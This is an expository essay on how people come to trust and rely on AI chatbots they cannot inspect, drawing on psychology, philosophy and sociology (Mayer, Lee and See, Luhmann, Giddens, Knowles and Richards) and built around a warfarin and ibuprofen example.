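# How users form trust in AI models through institutional and interface cues

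## What it means to trust or rely on a model one cannot inspect

Researchers in psychology, philosophy, sociology and computer system design study trust in AI models, meaning how people decide whether to act on the output of a chatbot or similar program when they cannot see how the program produced it. Users rely instead on what they can perceive, such as the name of the company behind the model, the look of the screen, the tone of the answer, a warning at the foot of the page, or a statement that some authority oversees the company. These signs are usually called cues. Much of the research is about which cues people rely on and whether those cues are related to the quality of the answers.

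A woman with a sore back who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, might ask a chatbot whether she can also take ibuprofen. The correct answer is that she should not do so without talking to a doctor or pharmacist, because the combination raises the risk of bleeding. She can judge whether the answer makes sense, rephrase the question to see if the answer changes, open any linked pages, read the ibuprofen leaflet or ring a pharmacist. She can also see which company runs the chatbot. But she cannot see what text the company trained the model on or how the model turned her question into a reply, and she cannot tell how often it gets this type of question wrong or whether this reply is wrong. She learns little from experience, because if she takes the tablets on bad advice and nothing happens, the advice will look good. Checking also takes some of the time she hoped to save, and if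 she rings a pharmacist after every answer, she saves none.

### Trust, reliance and the two errors

The most widely used definition of trust comes from a paper about people at work, *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995). It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the truster, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". Because of that last condition, the definition also applies well to a program whose workings users cannot see. A person can be willing to take a risk in this sense without ever taking it.

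Lee and See (2004) applied the idea to technology in *Trust in automation*, a review of research on autopilots, factory controllers and other machinery. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a person or a machine, will help someone achieve her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she stands to lose something. They took from social psychology a chain in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude in this chain and reliance is the behaviour. In the warfarin case, reliance is taking or not taking the tablets because of the model's answer.

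People can trust a system without relying on it, and the reverse is also true. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it or find doing so more trouble than it is worth. The woman with the sore back might distrust the chatbot but follow its advice anyway because it is Sunday night and the pharmacy has closed. So a researcher who observes only people's behavior can easily misjudge how much they trust the system.

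Trustworthiness belongs to the model rather than the user, and consists of the qualities that would justify trust, whether or not anyone perceives them. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, a review of the psychology by Everett, Claessens and colleagues, also distinguishes trustworthiness from trust and trusting behaviour, and adds that people arrive at their trust in AI by inference. That inference can be wrong, so users may fail to trust a model that is excellent on drug interactions, or trust one that is poor on them.

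Reliance is appropriate when the user follows the model where it is right and does not follow it where it is wrong. That gives four possible outcomes for any one answer:

| | User follows the answer | User does not follow the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Model is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **Model is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Lee and See use the older engineering terms misuse and disuse for much the same failures. In their example of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They also describe disuse in some paper mills, where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

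Underreliance can be as harmful as overreliance, as the warfarin case shows. The woman takes the ibuprofen if she follows the model when it wrongly clears the drug, and also if she ignores the model when it correctly warns her against it. Researchers have several ways to quantify the four cells, but counting only one type of error reveals little about how well someone is using a model.

Lee and See base appropriate reliance on a match between trust and capability, which they describe in three respects. Calibration is how closely a person's trust in the machine corresponds to its capability. Resolution is how finely her trust distinguishes between levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in capability barely changes her trust. Specificity is whether her trust attaches to particular functions and moments or to the whole system over the long run. Specific trust is hard to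 form with chatbots because users type requests for a birthday poem and questions about anticoagulants into the same box, and the provider may replace the model without the user noticing.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Earlier lists of what makes one party trust another ranged from one item to ten. Mayer and colleagues reduced them to three perceptions. Ability is the other party's skill in a particular domain. Benevolence is how far the truster believes the other party wants to do her good, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is her perception that the other party keeps to principles she finds acceptable. They also include the truster's propensity to trust, a fairly stable trait that matters most before she knows anything about the other party.

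Their example is an employee deciding whether to trust a possible mentor. A brilliant manager with a spotless reputation may not particularly care about the employee, who would then take a risk by admitting a mistake. A kind manager who does not know how the company works could damage the employee's career. A lack of ability, integrity or benevolence can undermine trust, and strength in one does not reliably make up for weakness in another.

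Ability applies fairly easily to AI models, and it remains specific to a domain, so months of well-written letters are evidence of a model's ability to write letters, not of its ability at other tasks. Benevolence and integrity are harder to apply, and Mayer and colleagues restricted their definition of trust to a party whom the truster perceives as acting "with volition". Lee and See address this by mapping the three onto features of a machine. Ability becomes performance, or what the automation does. Integrity becomes process, or how it operates and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Benevolence becomes purpose, or why the designers built it and whether people are using it for that.

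This works well enough for an autopilot because pilots receive training on its performance, process and purpose. A chatbot user sees only some of the performance and almost nothing of the process, and learns about the purpose mainly from what the provider chooses to publish. Lee and See describe how people fill such gaps by inferring the process from the performance, or the performance from what they know of the designer's intent. Chatbot users have to rely mostly on such inferences. Mayer and colleagues also proposed that integrity matters most at the start of a relationship, because third parties can vouch for it before the two sides have dealt with each other. If that holds for AI, a new user's trust will depend heavily on what others say about the provider, and much of it will form before she first uses the chatbot.

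### Whether anyone can trust a machine

A model's purpose is its designer's purpose, and the model itself may have no motives at all. For that reason, many philosophers hold that people can rely on machines but cannot trust them. They argue that trusting someone means being open to betrayal, not only disappointment, and that a model cannot betray anyone because it has no commitments to break.

The contrast between betrayal and disappointment comes from the philosopher Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which defines trust as reliance on another's good will. Kant's neighbours set their clocks by his walks. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they relied on his habits, not on his good will towards them. People also often keep relying on others after they stop trusting them. After a poisoning scare, shoppers still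 buy food at the local shop because they have to eat, and they count on the poisoner's fear of the new security guards.

Later philosophers mostly gave up the part about good will, partly because of Onora O'Neill's counterexample that a patient can trust a doctor purely for her professionalism. They kept betrayal as the mark of trust and looked for something else to explain it. Katherine Hawley proposed commitment. The University of St Andrews' *Prof. Katherine Hawley on Trust, Distrust, and Commitment* explains her view that trusting someone to do something means believing she has a commitment to do it and relying on her to follow through, while distrusting her means believing in the commitment but not relying on her. The commitment may be implicit, as between old friends. One advantage of the account is that it allows for cases where neither attitude fits. For example, a patient has no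 cause to distrust a doctor who declines to prescribe opioids, because the doctor never committed to supplying them.

The remaining claim is that a model has no commitments. This is not quite as obvious for a chatbot as it is for a chair, because a chatbot's output often contains sentences in the form of a promise, but that form is not enough to make a commitment. Hawley (2016), in *Trust, Distrust, and Epistemic Injustice*, compares a friend who fails to turn up for coffee with coffee that fails to keep her awake. The friend owes an apology, and has a moral flaw if she does it regularly, whereas the response to the coffee is to try another brand. People who get bad answers from a chatbot mostly switch to a different one too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* quotes a more permissive line from the philosopher Karen Jones, that "only agents, natural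 or artificial, can be trusted", which would allow trust in a machine if it were enough of an agent. Models that carry out long tasks for a user come closer to that than a chatbot answering a question about ibuprofen. But acting for someone does not in itself mean owing her anything, so the claim looks right for the models people use now.

One can accept all this and still hold that users were trusting the provider rather than the model. Hawley's own example fits this view, since it would be confused to resent the coffee but reasonable to resent the barista who served decaf by mistake. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg takes the same view of designed objects in general, so that anger at a broken phone is really anger at its manufacturer. Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026) reach a similar position in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, drawing on relational ethics and the African philosophy of Ubuntu.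 They describe trust in AI as trust in the relationships it mediates, whose parties include developers and lawmakers, and they warn that calling artefacts trustworthy can hide the responsibility of the people who made them.

This reply has considerable merit, since companies make public commitments and can break them, but it settles less than it seems to. If commitment is what matters, the answer depends on what the provider has committed itself to, and a company that prints a warning under every answer that the model can make mistakes has declined to vouch for that particular answer. The user may have grounds to feel betrayed if the company lied about its testing, but not if it tested honestly and the model was wrong about ibuprofen. People also rely on providers in ways that are not trust in Baier's sense. She notes that shoppers can rely on a shopkeeper's concern for his profits and also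 trust him to want his customers unharmed, and a chatbot's users may be doing either or both. Hawley doubted whether we need a concept of trust for groups and organisations at all, since reliability might be enough.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, raises two further objections to treating all trust in a model as trust in its makers. First, the makers of machine-learning systems don't fully understand them, so the makers' intentions explain only part of what the systems do. Second, whether we can trust an object is often a separate question from whether we can trust its manufacturer. A climber looking at an old rope wonders whether it will hold after everything that has happened to it, not whether its manufacturer meant well. Similarly, the woman with the sore back wants to know whether she can rely on this answer.

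Nguyen replies that trust need not be trust in an agent. In one form of trust, he argues, people stop asking whether a thing will do its job. A walker who trusts firm ground in this way thinks about something else. When she crosses a muddy field full of gopher holes, she tests each step, and even when she puts her weight down she relies on the ground without trusting it. Because this kind of trust is a general disposition not to question, it comes in degrees and survives occasional doubt. When people stop questioning a thing, they make it part of their own thinking and acting, so when it fails they feel not just disappointed but betrayed, as they do by a faulty memory or a shaking hand.

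He accepts Baier's test and denies that betrayal always needs a broken commitment. He acknowledges that philosophers who work on trust tend to find talk of being "betrayed by the ground" bizarre. But he is not claiming that the ground has done anything wrong, or that his account should replace the others. Much of the disagreement is therefore about wording, and what he describes certainly happens. Ferrario and Loi (2022), writing about medical AI, use a related idea called trust as anti-monitoring, which ties trust to how much the user needs to watch the system while using it.

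Nguyen's view of trust as not questioning fits less well with the definition used by Mayer and colleagues, who require the truster to recognise the risk. They cite the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, for whom a person who does not consider the alternatives, like someone who leaves the house each morning without a weapon, has confidence rather than trust. In her first week with a chatbot, a user may weigh the risk of following an answer and accept it. Six months later she may simply ask and act. By Mayer and colleagues' definition she has stopped trusting the chatbot, while by Nguyen's she has only now started. The later state is probably more dangerous if the model is unreliable, since nothing in it prompts her to check.

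The argument against trusting machines succeeds for trust in the moral sense, the kind that makes resentment fitting when someone betrays it. Such trust is appropriate only toward people, and perhaps firms. The argument does not apply to trust in the plainer sense of being willing to be vulnerable to something because one expects it to do what one needs. This kind of trust does not require good will or a promise from the thing trusted, and most experiments and surveys on AI use the word in this sense.

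### When trust is warranted

In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, a talk about public life in general, O'Neill argues that the aim should be trust intelligently placed and intelligently refused, which means judging how trustworthy particular people are in particular matters. "More trust is not an intelligent aim in this life," she says, citing the investors who were ruined because they trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff with their savings. Her objection applies to AI too, since companies and governments often speak of building trust in it as though more were better. *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a lecture at Gresham College, adds that trust is valuable to those who place it only if they place it well, but that badly placed trust can be very valuable to someone in the business of duping others. If a product gains users' trust without becoming more accurate, its provider benefits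 but its users do not.

People who are inclined to trust automation are not necessarily gullible. Lee and See report an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, while low scorers caught 18.7%. The result surprised the field. Lee and See tentatively suggest that people inclined to trust may be better at adjusting their trust to the machine's performance, but say this needs more research.

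In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Jacovi and colleagues treat trust in a model as trust that some contract will hold, for example that the model will give correct drug information or will not disclose what users type. The contract may be explicit or implicit. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is able to keep to it. A user's trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it, and unwarranted if something else does, even if the model happens to be trustworthy.

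The causal condition separates warranted trust from trust that merely turns out well. Suppose the chatbot is very good on drug interactions, and the woman trusts it because it writes in the calm, orderly manner of a doctor. Her reliance turns out to be appropriate, but her trust is still unwarranted, because she would trust it just as much if the provider swapped in a worse model with the same manner. If her trust had come from a record of correct answers to questions like hers, the swap would eventually have shaken it. So nobody can establish that trust is warranted from a single good outcome, or even a run of them, without knowing what the user based that trust on.

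Jacovi and colleagues say warranted trust can be intrinsic, when the user can follow the model's reasoning and finds it sound, or extrinsic, when it rests on the model's observed behaviour, such as test results or a track record. A lay user with a medical question has little basis for either. She does not know enough pharmacology to assess the reasoning, and any explanation on the screen may not reflect how the model reached its answer. She also has no test results of her own. Her trust, if warranted, will therefore usually be second-hand, based on cues that depend in some way on how the model performs.

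Refusing to trust a model can be warranted too. Amugongo and colleagues point out that people with experience of surveillance or discrimination may rationally distrust an AI system that meets every formal standard. They also argue that trustworthiness is a relation people live through over time, not a property a system can have by meeting standards. That seems right about how communities come to trust institutions. But when someone asks a model whether to take ibuprofen with warfarin, it matters that the answer can be wrong however good the relationship is.

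### What questionnaires measure

Most of what researchers know about trust as an attitude comes from asking people. Older scales for technology focus on whether a system is reliable, accurate and easy to use. In *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) thought this too narrow for systems that hold conversations, so they built the Human-AI Trust Scale. They drew items from existing scales and interviews, then surveyed people in China and the United States in two waves. They used 1,546 responses to identify the scale's underlying structure and another 1,426 to test it. The scale has four dimensions: affective trust, competence trust, benevolence and integrity, and perceived risk. They also sorted respondents into six profiles according to how these dimensions combine.

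The result differs from the model of Mayer and colleagues in two ways. Competence is a separate dimension, as ability is in their model, but benevolence and integrity have merged into one, perhaps because people answering questions about a chatbot have little basis for telling the two apart. The result also has a separate dimension for feeling, which the older model did not have. Respondents evidently will answer questions about an AI model's benevolence, even if philosophers object to the idea.

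A scale like this measures users' trust but not the quality of their chatbots, so a high score could reflect warranted trust in an accurate model or misplaced trust in a poor one. It also does not record what people do with a particular answer. Sun and colleagues relate their profiles to usage patterns, but someone can use a model every day and follow its wrong answers as readily as its right ones. Any questionnaire would also have trouble measuring the attitude Nguyen describes, because if trusting something means having stopped wondering whether it is reliable, asking people how reliable they find it makes them wonder again.

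## System trust: relying on the arrangements behind a model

If the woman with the sore back does ring a pharmacist, she will know little more about him than about the chatbot. She has never seen his exam results and cannot follow his reasoning about clotting. She will probably take his advice anyway, because she assumes that pharmacists need a licence and may lose it if they give dangerous advice. Sociologists call this system trust. Lewis and Weigert (1985), in *Trust as a Social Reality*, define it as trust "in the functioning of bureaucratic sanctions and safeguards, especially the legal system". Whether people can trust AI models in the same way depends on what sanctions and safeguards stand behind a model, and whether users know or care about them.

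### Luhmann on complexity and confidence

The idea of system trust comes mainly from the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who published a short book on trust in 1968. He started from the problem that the future holds far more possibilities than anyone can plan for. If a man buying a sandwich tried to consider every risk, such as spoiled chicken, a card machine that copies his details or a collapsing ceiling, he would never finish. Trust is one way to deal with this problem. Luhmann (2017), in *Trust and Power*, a revised English edition of that book and a later one, describes it as a way to "prune the future so as to measure up to the present". People who trust act as though most of the bad outcomes will not happen.

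In principle, people could simplify their lives by predicting which outcomes are likely and ignoring the rest, but Lewis and Weigert point out that nobody has the time or information to do this for everything. Trust is quicker because it goes beyond the evidence, which Luhmann called overdrawing on the information one has. Distrust simplifies life too, since a suspicious person at least knows to keep watch and insist on safeguards. This explains why people need to trust something, but it doesn't show that what they trust deserves it.

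In a small community, people mostly deal with those they know, and they stay honest partly because a betrayal would hurt both sides. In a large society, they deal mostly with strangers. Lewis and Weigert describe someone who buys an appliance from a salesperson she has never met because the manufacturer offers a warranty. Strangers also sell each other houses because they know the state will enforce the contract. On Luhmann's account, people extend system trust when "everything seems in proper order", and each person trusts partly on the assumption that others do. Both points are worrying for AI, because a product can look orderly and have many users without anyone having checked it.

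Luhmann's *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust* (2000, first published in 1988) distinguishes trust from confidence. People out for a Sunday walk have confidence that the cars will stay on the road. They ignore the danger because it is rare and because they would not know what else to do. For Luhmann, someone who buys a used car or hires a new babysitter is trusting, because she could avoid the risk by giving up the benefit. She must also stand to lose more than she hopes to gain, or her choice is just a sensible calculation. When confidence fails, people blame others, but when trust fails they also regret their own choice.

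The same relationship can shift between confidence and trust. Luhmann thought that elections may turn confidence in politicians into trust, and that trust reverts to confidence when voters decide that voting changes nothing. A patient can see a visit to the doctor either way. People need confidence in money to take part in the economy at all, and trust to invest it in one thing rather than another.

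### Giddens on money and staircases

*The Consequences of Modernity* (Giddens, 1990) gives the best-known account of what people trust when they trust a system. Anthony Giddens, a British sociologist, calls such systems abstract and divides them into symbolic tokens and expert systems. Symbolic tokens, mainly money in his account, pass from hand to hand regardless of who holds them. A shopkeeper accepts a banknote from a stranger because she presumes that other people she will never meet will honour it, and the stranger's character hardly matters. Expert systems, in his sense, are the bodies of technical and professional knowledge that shape people's everyday surroundings, not the older AI programs of the same name. Giddens walks upstairs at home without fear, although he knows that the structure could collapse and knows very little about how the architect and the builder worked. He has to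 trust their competence to some degree, but he mainly trusts the expert knowledge that they applied.

Giddens gives several reasons for this faith. People have found that these systems generally work, and regulators license machines and monitor aircraft manufacturers. He suggests that schools also contribute by teaching science as nearly certain, which passes on a general respect for technical knowledge. The resulting attitude mixes deference with scepticism. Someone who dislikes fluoridated water may buy bottled water or even move house, but hardly anyone gives up piped water altogether.

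For Giddens, trust in a system is faith that its technical principles are correct. This account fits a chatbot less well than a staircase, because structural engineers can explain why a staircase holds. Developers can explain how they trained an AI model but, as Nguyen noted, do not fully understand what it does as a result. The user's faith therefore rests on less expert knowledge and depends more on whether someone has tested the model's answers, and on what happens to the provider when those answers are wrong.

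Giddens also disagreed with Luhmann about choice. He thought trust was usually a continuous state, and a type of confidence rather than an alternative to it. In modern life, he argued, it is often "tacit acceptance of circumstances in which other alternatives are largely foreclosed". Frederiksen's interview study, *Trust in the face of uncertainty*, gives him some support. Frederiksen found that trusting and weighing risks are better understood as different ways of managing uncertainty than as parts of one decision. It seems right, then, that people can trust without deliberating. Luhmann's distinction is still useful, because people who believe they had a choice behave differently after a disappointment from people who believe they had none.

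### Other sources of trust between strangers

In 1986, the American sociologist Lynne Zucker distinguished three sources of trust. Characteristic-based trust comes from who someone is, as when a shopkeeper gives credit to a customer from her own village. Process-based trust comes from past dealings, such as years of honest repairs at the same garage. Institution-based trust comes from formal arrangements, such as an accountant's licence, or an escrow account that holds a buyer's money until the seller delivers. Zucker argued that immigration, internal migration and business failures in the United States between 1840 and 1920 disrupted the older ways of producing trust. Much of people's trust then came from professional credentials, regulation and financial intermediaries instead.

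AI users are in a similar position to the newcomers in Zucker's history. A chatbot has no home community, although its maker has a nationality and a reputation. Users can learn little from past dealings about whether to trust it on questions such as drug interactions, so they are left with formal arrangements. Bachmann (2007), in *Trust and institutions*, reviewed research on business relationships and identified four situations in which institutions can help people build trust: early in a relationship, when trust has to form quickly, when the transaction is unusual, and when the institutions themselves are relatively strong. A worried user asking an unfamiliar chatbot a question at night is in the first three situations, but it is much less clear whether strong institutions stand behind the answer.

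In 1998 the management researchers D. Harrison McKnight, Larry Cummings and Norman Chervany asked why people who have just met at work often trust each other a good deal. Part of their answer was two beliefs people hold about the setting. Structural assurance is the belief that contracts, guarantees, laws or similar protections make a good outcome likely. A shopper who types her card number into an unfamiliar website has it if she expects the card company to refund her after a fraud. Situational normality is the belief that things will go well because the situation looks as it should. A customer who sees counters, a queue and staff in suits at a bank has no particular reason to worry about her deposit.

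Situational normality and structural assurance are both beliefs, so either can be false. Fraudsters exploit situational normality when they copy a bank's website and logo. An AI provider can easily create it with a familiar text box and quick, fluent replies. Structural assurance is harder to provide honestly, because someone has to be willing to pay compensation or impose penalties when things go wrong.

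### Knowles and Richards on why the public distrusts AI

*The Sanction of Authority* (Knowles and Richards, 2021) uses the sociology of system trust to explain public distrust of AI. It starts from the claim that members of the public cannot assess individual AI systems. Knowles and Richards apply the model of trust proposed by Mayer and colleagues, under which a person would need technical knowledge and would have to keep monitoring a system's behavior to form a belief about its ability. She would also have to understand the risk to decide whether to accept it, and she would need a real choice to act on her decision. Often she does not know that she is dealing with AI. The claim that the public cannot assess AI systems is sound for most purposes, although people can judge some answers, such as a summary of a document they have read.

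They argue that people cope with other complex systems by trusting sanctions and safeguards instead of checking for themselves. Following Giddens's theory of social structure, they say that a trusted institution needs recognisable signs, norms that it visibly enforces, and people with the power to enforce them. In medicine these might be the white coat, the standards of the profession and a regulator that can stop a doctor from practising. Trust suffers if nobody punishes rule-breakers or if a sign can mean almost anything. People also trust more when the system places checks on those in power.

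This part of the argument comes from theory rather than data, and it is probably too narrow. Giddens gave experience and schooling as reasons for trust, alongside regulators. Few airline passengers could name the body that certified their aircraft, but most know that planes rarely crash. Good regulation is one reason crashes are rare, so safeguards may produce much of passengers' trust indirectly, even if passengers don't notice them.

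Knowles and Richards, however, think that people do need to see these arrangements, and that in AI there was little to see. Laws on consumer protection, product liability, discrimination and data protection already applied to AI, but authorities found them hard to enforce against opaque systems. People whom an algorithm treats unfairly may never notice and so never complain. Companies and governments had published many ethical principles, but nobody had to follow them. Televised hearings in which members of Congress questioned Facebook left the impression that politicians understood too little to make good laws. There has been more to see since 2021, most obviously the European Union's AI Act. By their argument, though, a law does little for trust if most people have not heard of it or have never seen anyone enforce it.

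Knowles and Richards conclude that the public distrusts AI because it senses that these structures are missing, and that people's inability to understand how AI works has little to do with it. If so, explaining a model's workings to the public will not help. They suggest it may even do harm, because it implies that ordinary people are supposed to judge for themselves. People need to know that someone with the right skills can examine the system and has the authority to act on what they find. Knowles and Richards therefore want developers to document their systems in a standard form that outside auditors can inspect. Auditors would still need explanations of how the systems work. They also want rulings on particular systems to build up into something like case law.

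The paper contains no survey or experiment that could separate the effect of missing structures from other causes of distrust. Its account of public opinion includes several such causes: old stories about machines that escape their makers, marketing that presents AI as magic, and the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which the press portrayed AI as a tool for manipulating voters. Any of these could make people wary even if a competent regulator existed. Experiments in which researchers tell people about oversight and measure whether they trust a system more are a better test of the causal claim.

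Knowles and Richards are more convincing when they argue that the public has good reason not to trust AI until someone can hold its makers to account. Their argument does not depend on what causes distrust. Someone who cannot check a system, and has no reason to think anyone else has, would be trusting it blindly. But enforcement helps that person only if it catches bad models, because an audit that passes every model does not justify trust by the standard Jacovi and colleagues set for warranted trust.

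The title of their paper refers to approval by an authority. That authority is "AI-as-an-institution", their term for the wider ecosystem that sets the rules for companies that make or use AI and has the resources to enforce them. The term excludes the companies themselves, so someone might think highly of a particular company without having any institutional trust in this sense. A company's internal ethics board or self-awarded certificate does not supply this trust either, because the public would still be depending on the company's good intentions. When a company releases an untrustworthy model, the failure therefore belongs partly to the institution that allowed it.

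### Are people users of AI or subject to it?

Knowles and Richards wrote before ChatGPT came out, and one of their starting points is now dated. They wrote, "The general public are not users of AI; they are subject to AI," because people did not choose AI as they would a product in a shop. That is still true of a job applicant whose CV a model has screened without her knowledge. But more than a billion people now use AI, and many of them open a chatbot because they want to. The same person may use one AI system and be subject to another on the same day.

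This affects one step in their reasoning, the claim that distrust would not push companies to improve because people who had never chosen AI could not reject it. Chatbot users can switch to a competitor or stop using chatbots, so providers have some reason to care what they think. However, users will leave mainly over faults they notice, such as slowness or an obviously wrong date. Bad advice about warfarin that does no visible harm gives them no reason to leave. The case for outside checks therefore still holds, since even users who can leave cannot judge most of what they get.

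Luhmann's idea of trust fits a new user with a serious question quite well. The woman with the sore back could ring the pharmacist instead, and internal bleeding would be far worse for her than the trouble of calling. If it happened, she would probably blame herself as well as the chatbot. A notice that the model can make mistakes encourages her to blame herself, because it presents relying on the answer as her decision.

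A user who has stopped weighing the risk out of routine has what Luhmann called confidence. So do many people whose employer or search engine shows them AI output they didn't ask for. Luhmann distinguished confidence from trust by whether a person thinks they could avoid the relationship, so neither term will fit every user, or even the same user over time. As more products include AI, confidence will probably become more common than trust.

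People can also view a system differently from the part of it they deal with themselves. Luhmann observed that someone can have a bad opinion of bureaucracy or big corporations and still have good experiences with their own bank. Similarly, someone could tell a pollster that she distrusts AI and still ask a chatbot about her boiler without contradicting herself. Luhmann expected people who lack trust to withdraw from an activity, whereas those who lack confidence tend to carry on but feel alienated. If he was right, the number of people who use chatbots is a poor measure of how the public feels about being subject to AI.

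### The objection that trust is a relationship

Some writers doubt that rules and enforcement produce trust at all. An essay in The Hedgehog Review (2001) almost reverses Luhmann's terms, treating trust as what people need when they cannot have confidence, for instance because no system could impose sanctions. In these terms, a good regulator would give people confidence and reduce their need for trust. The disagreement is partly verbal, since Knowles and Richards also say that the public does not need to trust individual AI systems. But regulation does not get rid of trust altogether, since a user who accepts a model because an auditor passed it is trusting the auditor. Möllering (2005) argues that once people rely on institutions, the institutions themselves become objects of trust, and that a leap of faith always remains.

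Amugongo and colleagues make a more substantial objection. They see trust as a relationship, so they think that relying on certification schemes, fairness measures and documentation means mistaking compliance with rules for trust. A company can adopt principles and change nothing, which critics call ethics washing. Measures of fairness involve choices between values that no technical method can settle, and the people who design the tools tend to build in the assumptions of the regions that dominate AI. People who have historically faced discrimination may therefore doubt that the rules were written with them in mind, which gives them another reason to distrust even a system that meets every rule.

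For medicine, Amugongo and colleagues draw on the philosopher Cornelius Ewuoso, who argues that an opaque model limits the information clinicians and patients can exchange, leaves unclear who is responsible for a decision, and makes it harder for patients to make an informed one. Explaining the model is necessary but not sufficient to solve these problems. Amugongo and colleagues recommend that developers collaborate over a long period with the communities a system will affect, and record whom they consulted and how those people's values shaped the result. Their examples from healthcare and education illustrate this approach but cannot establish that it led people to trust the systems more, or more wisely.

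Economic sociology offers some support for the relational view. Shapiro, in *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust*, reports Mark Granovetter's argument that social relations, rather than contracts or authority structures, are mainly responsible for trust in economic life. By analogy, a colleague's recommendation may do more than any regulator to persuade someone to use a chatbot. But the colleague is usually no better able to assess its medical answers, so trust that spreads this way may be no better founded than before.

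Knowles and Richards can accept part of the objection. They want any official definition of trustworthy AI to address the public's actual concerns, and they expect lawsuits by members of the public to help shape the norms. Their main disagreement with Amugongo and colleagues is about who should judge. Knowles and Richards would leave that to trained specialists, while Amugongo and colleagues want communities to take part throughout a system's development.

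Long collaboration seems practical for a hospital introducing a model to patients it already serves, but it is much harder for the provider of a general chatbot with users in most countries. Luhmann's reason for the shift from personal trust to system trust was that people in a large society cannot get to know everyone they depend on. This applies to the chatbot's users, most of whom will never meet anyone who built or inspected the model. They will have to depend largely on rules and enforcement, and they can reasonably ask whose interests the rules protect.

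## Access points and facework: where users meet the system

Sociologists call a place where lay people meet a system's representatives an access point, and the conduct through which those representatives win trust for the system facework. A pharmacy counter is one example of an access point. Few people have read the rules that govern pharmacists or watched a regulator enforce them, so most of what they know about the system comes from the person at the counter, who wears a badge, looks up the dose and responds calmly to questions. Most people who use an AI model never meet anyone from the company behind it, so it is not obvious where their access point is or who does the facework.

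### From saving face to representing a system

The term "facework" comes from the sociologist Erving Goffman. In *Interaction Ritual* (1967), he observed that people in any encounter follow a "line", a pattern of words and gestures that conveys how they see the situation and themselves. Face is the positive value a person claims through the line others think she is following. Facework, in Goffman's definition as quoted by Knowles and Richards, is what she does to keep her conduct consistent with that claim.

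A dinner guest who presents himself as a wine expert, for instance, has to keep sounding like one. If he praises a corked bottle, he is in what Goffman called wrong face, because he has revealed something that doesn't fit his line. He will probably feel ashamed. The other guests may pretend not to notice, since people generally try to protect each other's face as well as their own. Encounters run smoothly because people accept each other's lines for the time being, often without believing them. But face is "only on loan" from society, which withdraws it from people who don't live up to it.

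Goffman's account of facework concerns the individual's own standing, and he mentions only in passing that someone who makes a good showing for himself can also make one for his profession. Giddens made this side effect his main point. He contrasted facework commitments, which are trust relations between people in each other's presence, with faceless commitments, or faith in abstract systems such as medicine and money. The two meet at access points. He thought the calm cheerfulness of cabin crew probably reassures passengers as much as any announcement about how safe flying is. It reassures them about both the crew member and the specialist knowledge behind her, which lay people cannot assess. Everyone understands that they are really trusting the system, but meeting a representative also reminds them that fallible people run it.

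Giddens also borrowed Goffman's distinction between frontstage and backstage. Experts keep much of their work out of sight, partly to concentrate and partly because patients who knew about every mistake on a hospital ward would trust the staff less. Facework can therefore maintain trust in an untrustworthy system. When it fails, a householder whose heating engineers never fix the boiler may learn to do it herself, and an investor who loses money on a broker's advice may put his savings elsewhere. Others keep using the system but become cynical about it.

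Neither account clearly explains how trust gets from the person to the system. Kroeger (2017), in *FACEWORK*, found that later writers had often confused Goffman's meaning of the term with Giddens's, and proposed a formal definition. As Knowles and Richards report it, facework turns trust in a person into trust in an institutional system, through the conduct of the system's representatives. These representatives must act with some agency, and observers must see them using the system's "rules and resources", so a pleasant manner alone is not enough.

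According to Kroeger (2012), in *Trusting Organizations*, an article about trust between companies, trust passes to the organisation when an outsider takes the representative's conduct as typical of it. Suppose a bank clerk notices an odd transfer and rings the customer. The customer will trust the bank more if she thinks it trains all its clerks to do this, but she will mainly trust the clerk if she thinks this one is unusually conscientious. Kroeger compares a representative's conduct to figure skating, in which the organisation prescribes the compulsory figures and the individual improvises the free skate. Outsiders often cannot tell which is which, so the organisation may get credit for one employee's talents. It does not escape blame so easily, because customers who consider a bad representative untypical may still wonder why the organisation gave him the job.

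### The white coat and what stands behind it

The "rules and resources" in Kroeger's definition are the signs, norms and powers that Knowles and Richards look for in a trusted institution. Giddens treated these as three dimensions of social structure, which he called signification (signs), legitimation (norms) and domination (power). A white coat in a hospital is an example of signification, because patients infer from it that the wearer is a doctor. Striking off a doctor for misconduct is an example of legitimation, because it shows that the profession's norms are real. Domination means power of any kind, good or bad. It includes control over things, such as the keys to the drugs cupboard, and over people, such as a regulator's power over doctors.

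Knowles and Richards argue that trust arises partly when people see that the three dimensions fit together. A doctor's coat reassures patients because they assume that someone would stop an impostor from wearing it. An AI model's medical answers can supply much of the first dimension, but only the first, through professional vocabulary, an orderly layout and a line advising the user to see a doctor. These features don't show whether anyone can penalise the provider for a wrong answer.

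Knowles and Richards list what representatives of AI should do and avoid if they want the public to trust it. On power, representatives should emphasise that people control AI, and mention that developers document their systems and that outside auditors inspect the documents. Grand promises about AI's future and public explanations of how models work are negative facework, meaning conduct that erodes trust in the system. On norms, representatives should publicise both the good that AI does and the harmful systems that have been found and withdrawn. If they display certificates, they should explain how rigorous the certification was. Hiding harmful systems erodes trust, and so does having every company certify itself. On meaning, representatives should say what they mean by "trustworthy" and connect it to what the public worries about. Giving purely technical reasons for trust does not help,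 nor does dwelling on how experts disagree about fairness.

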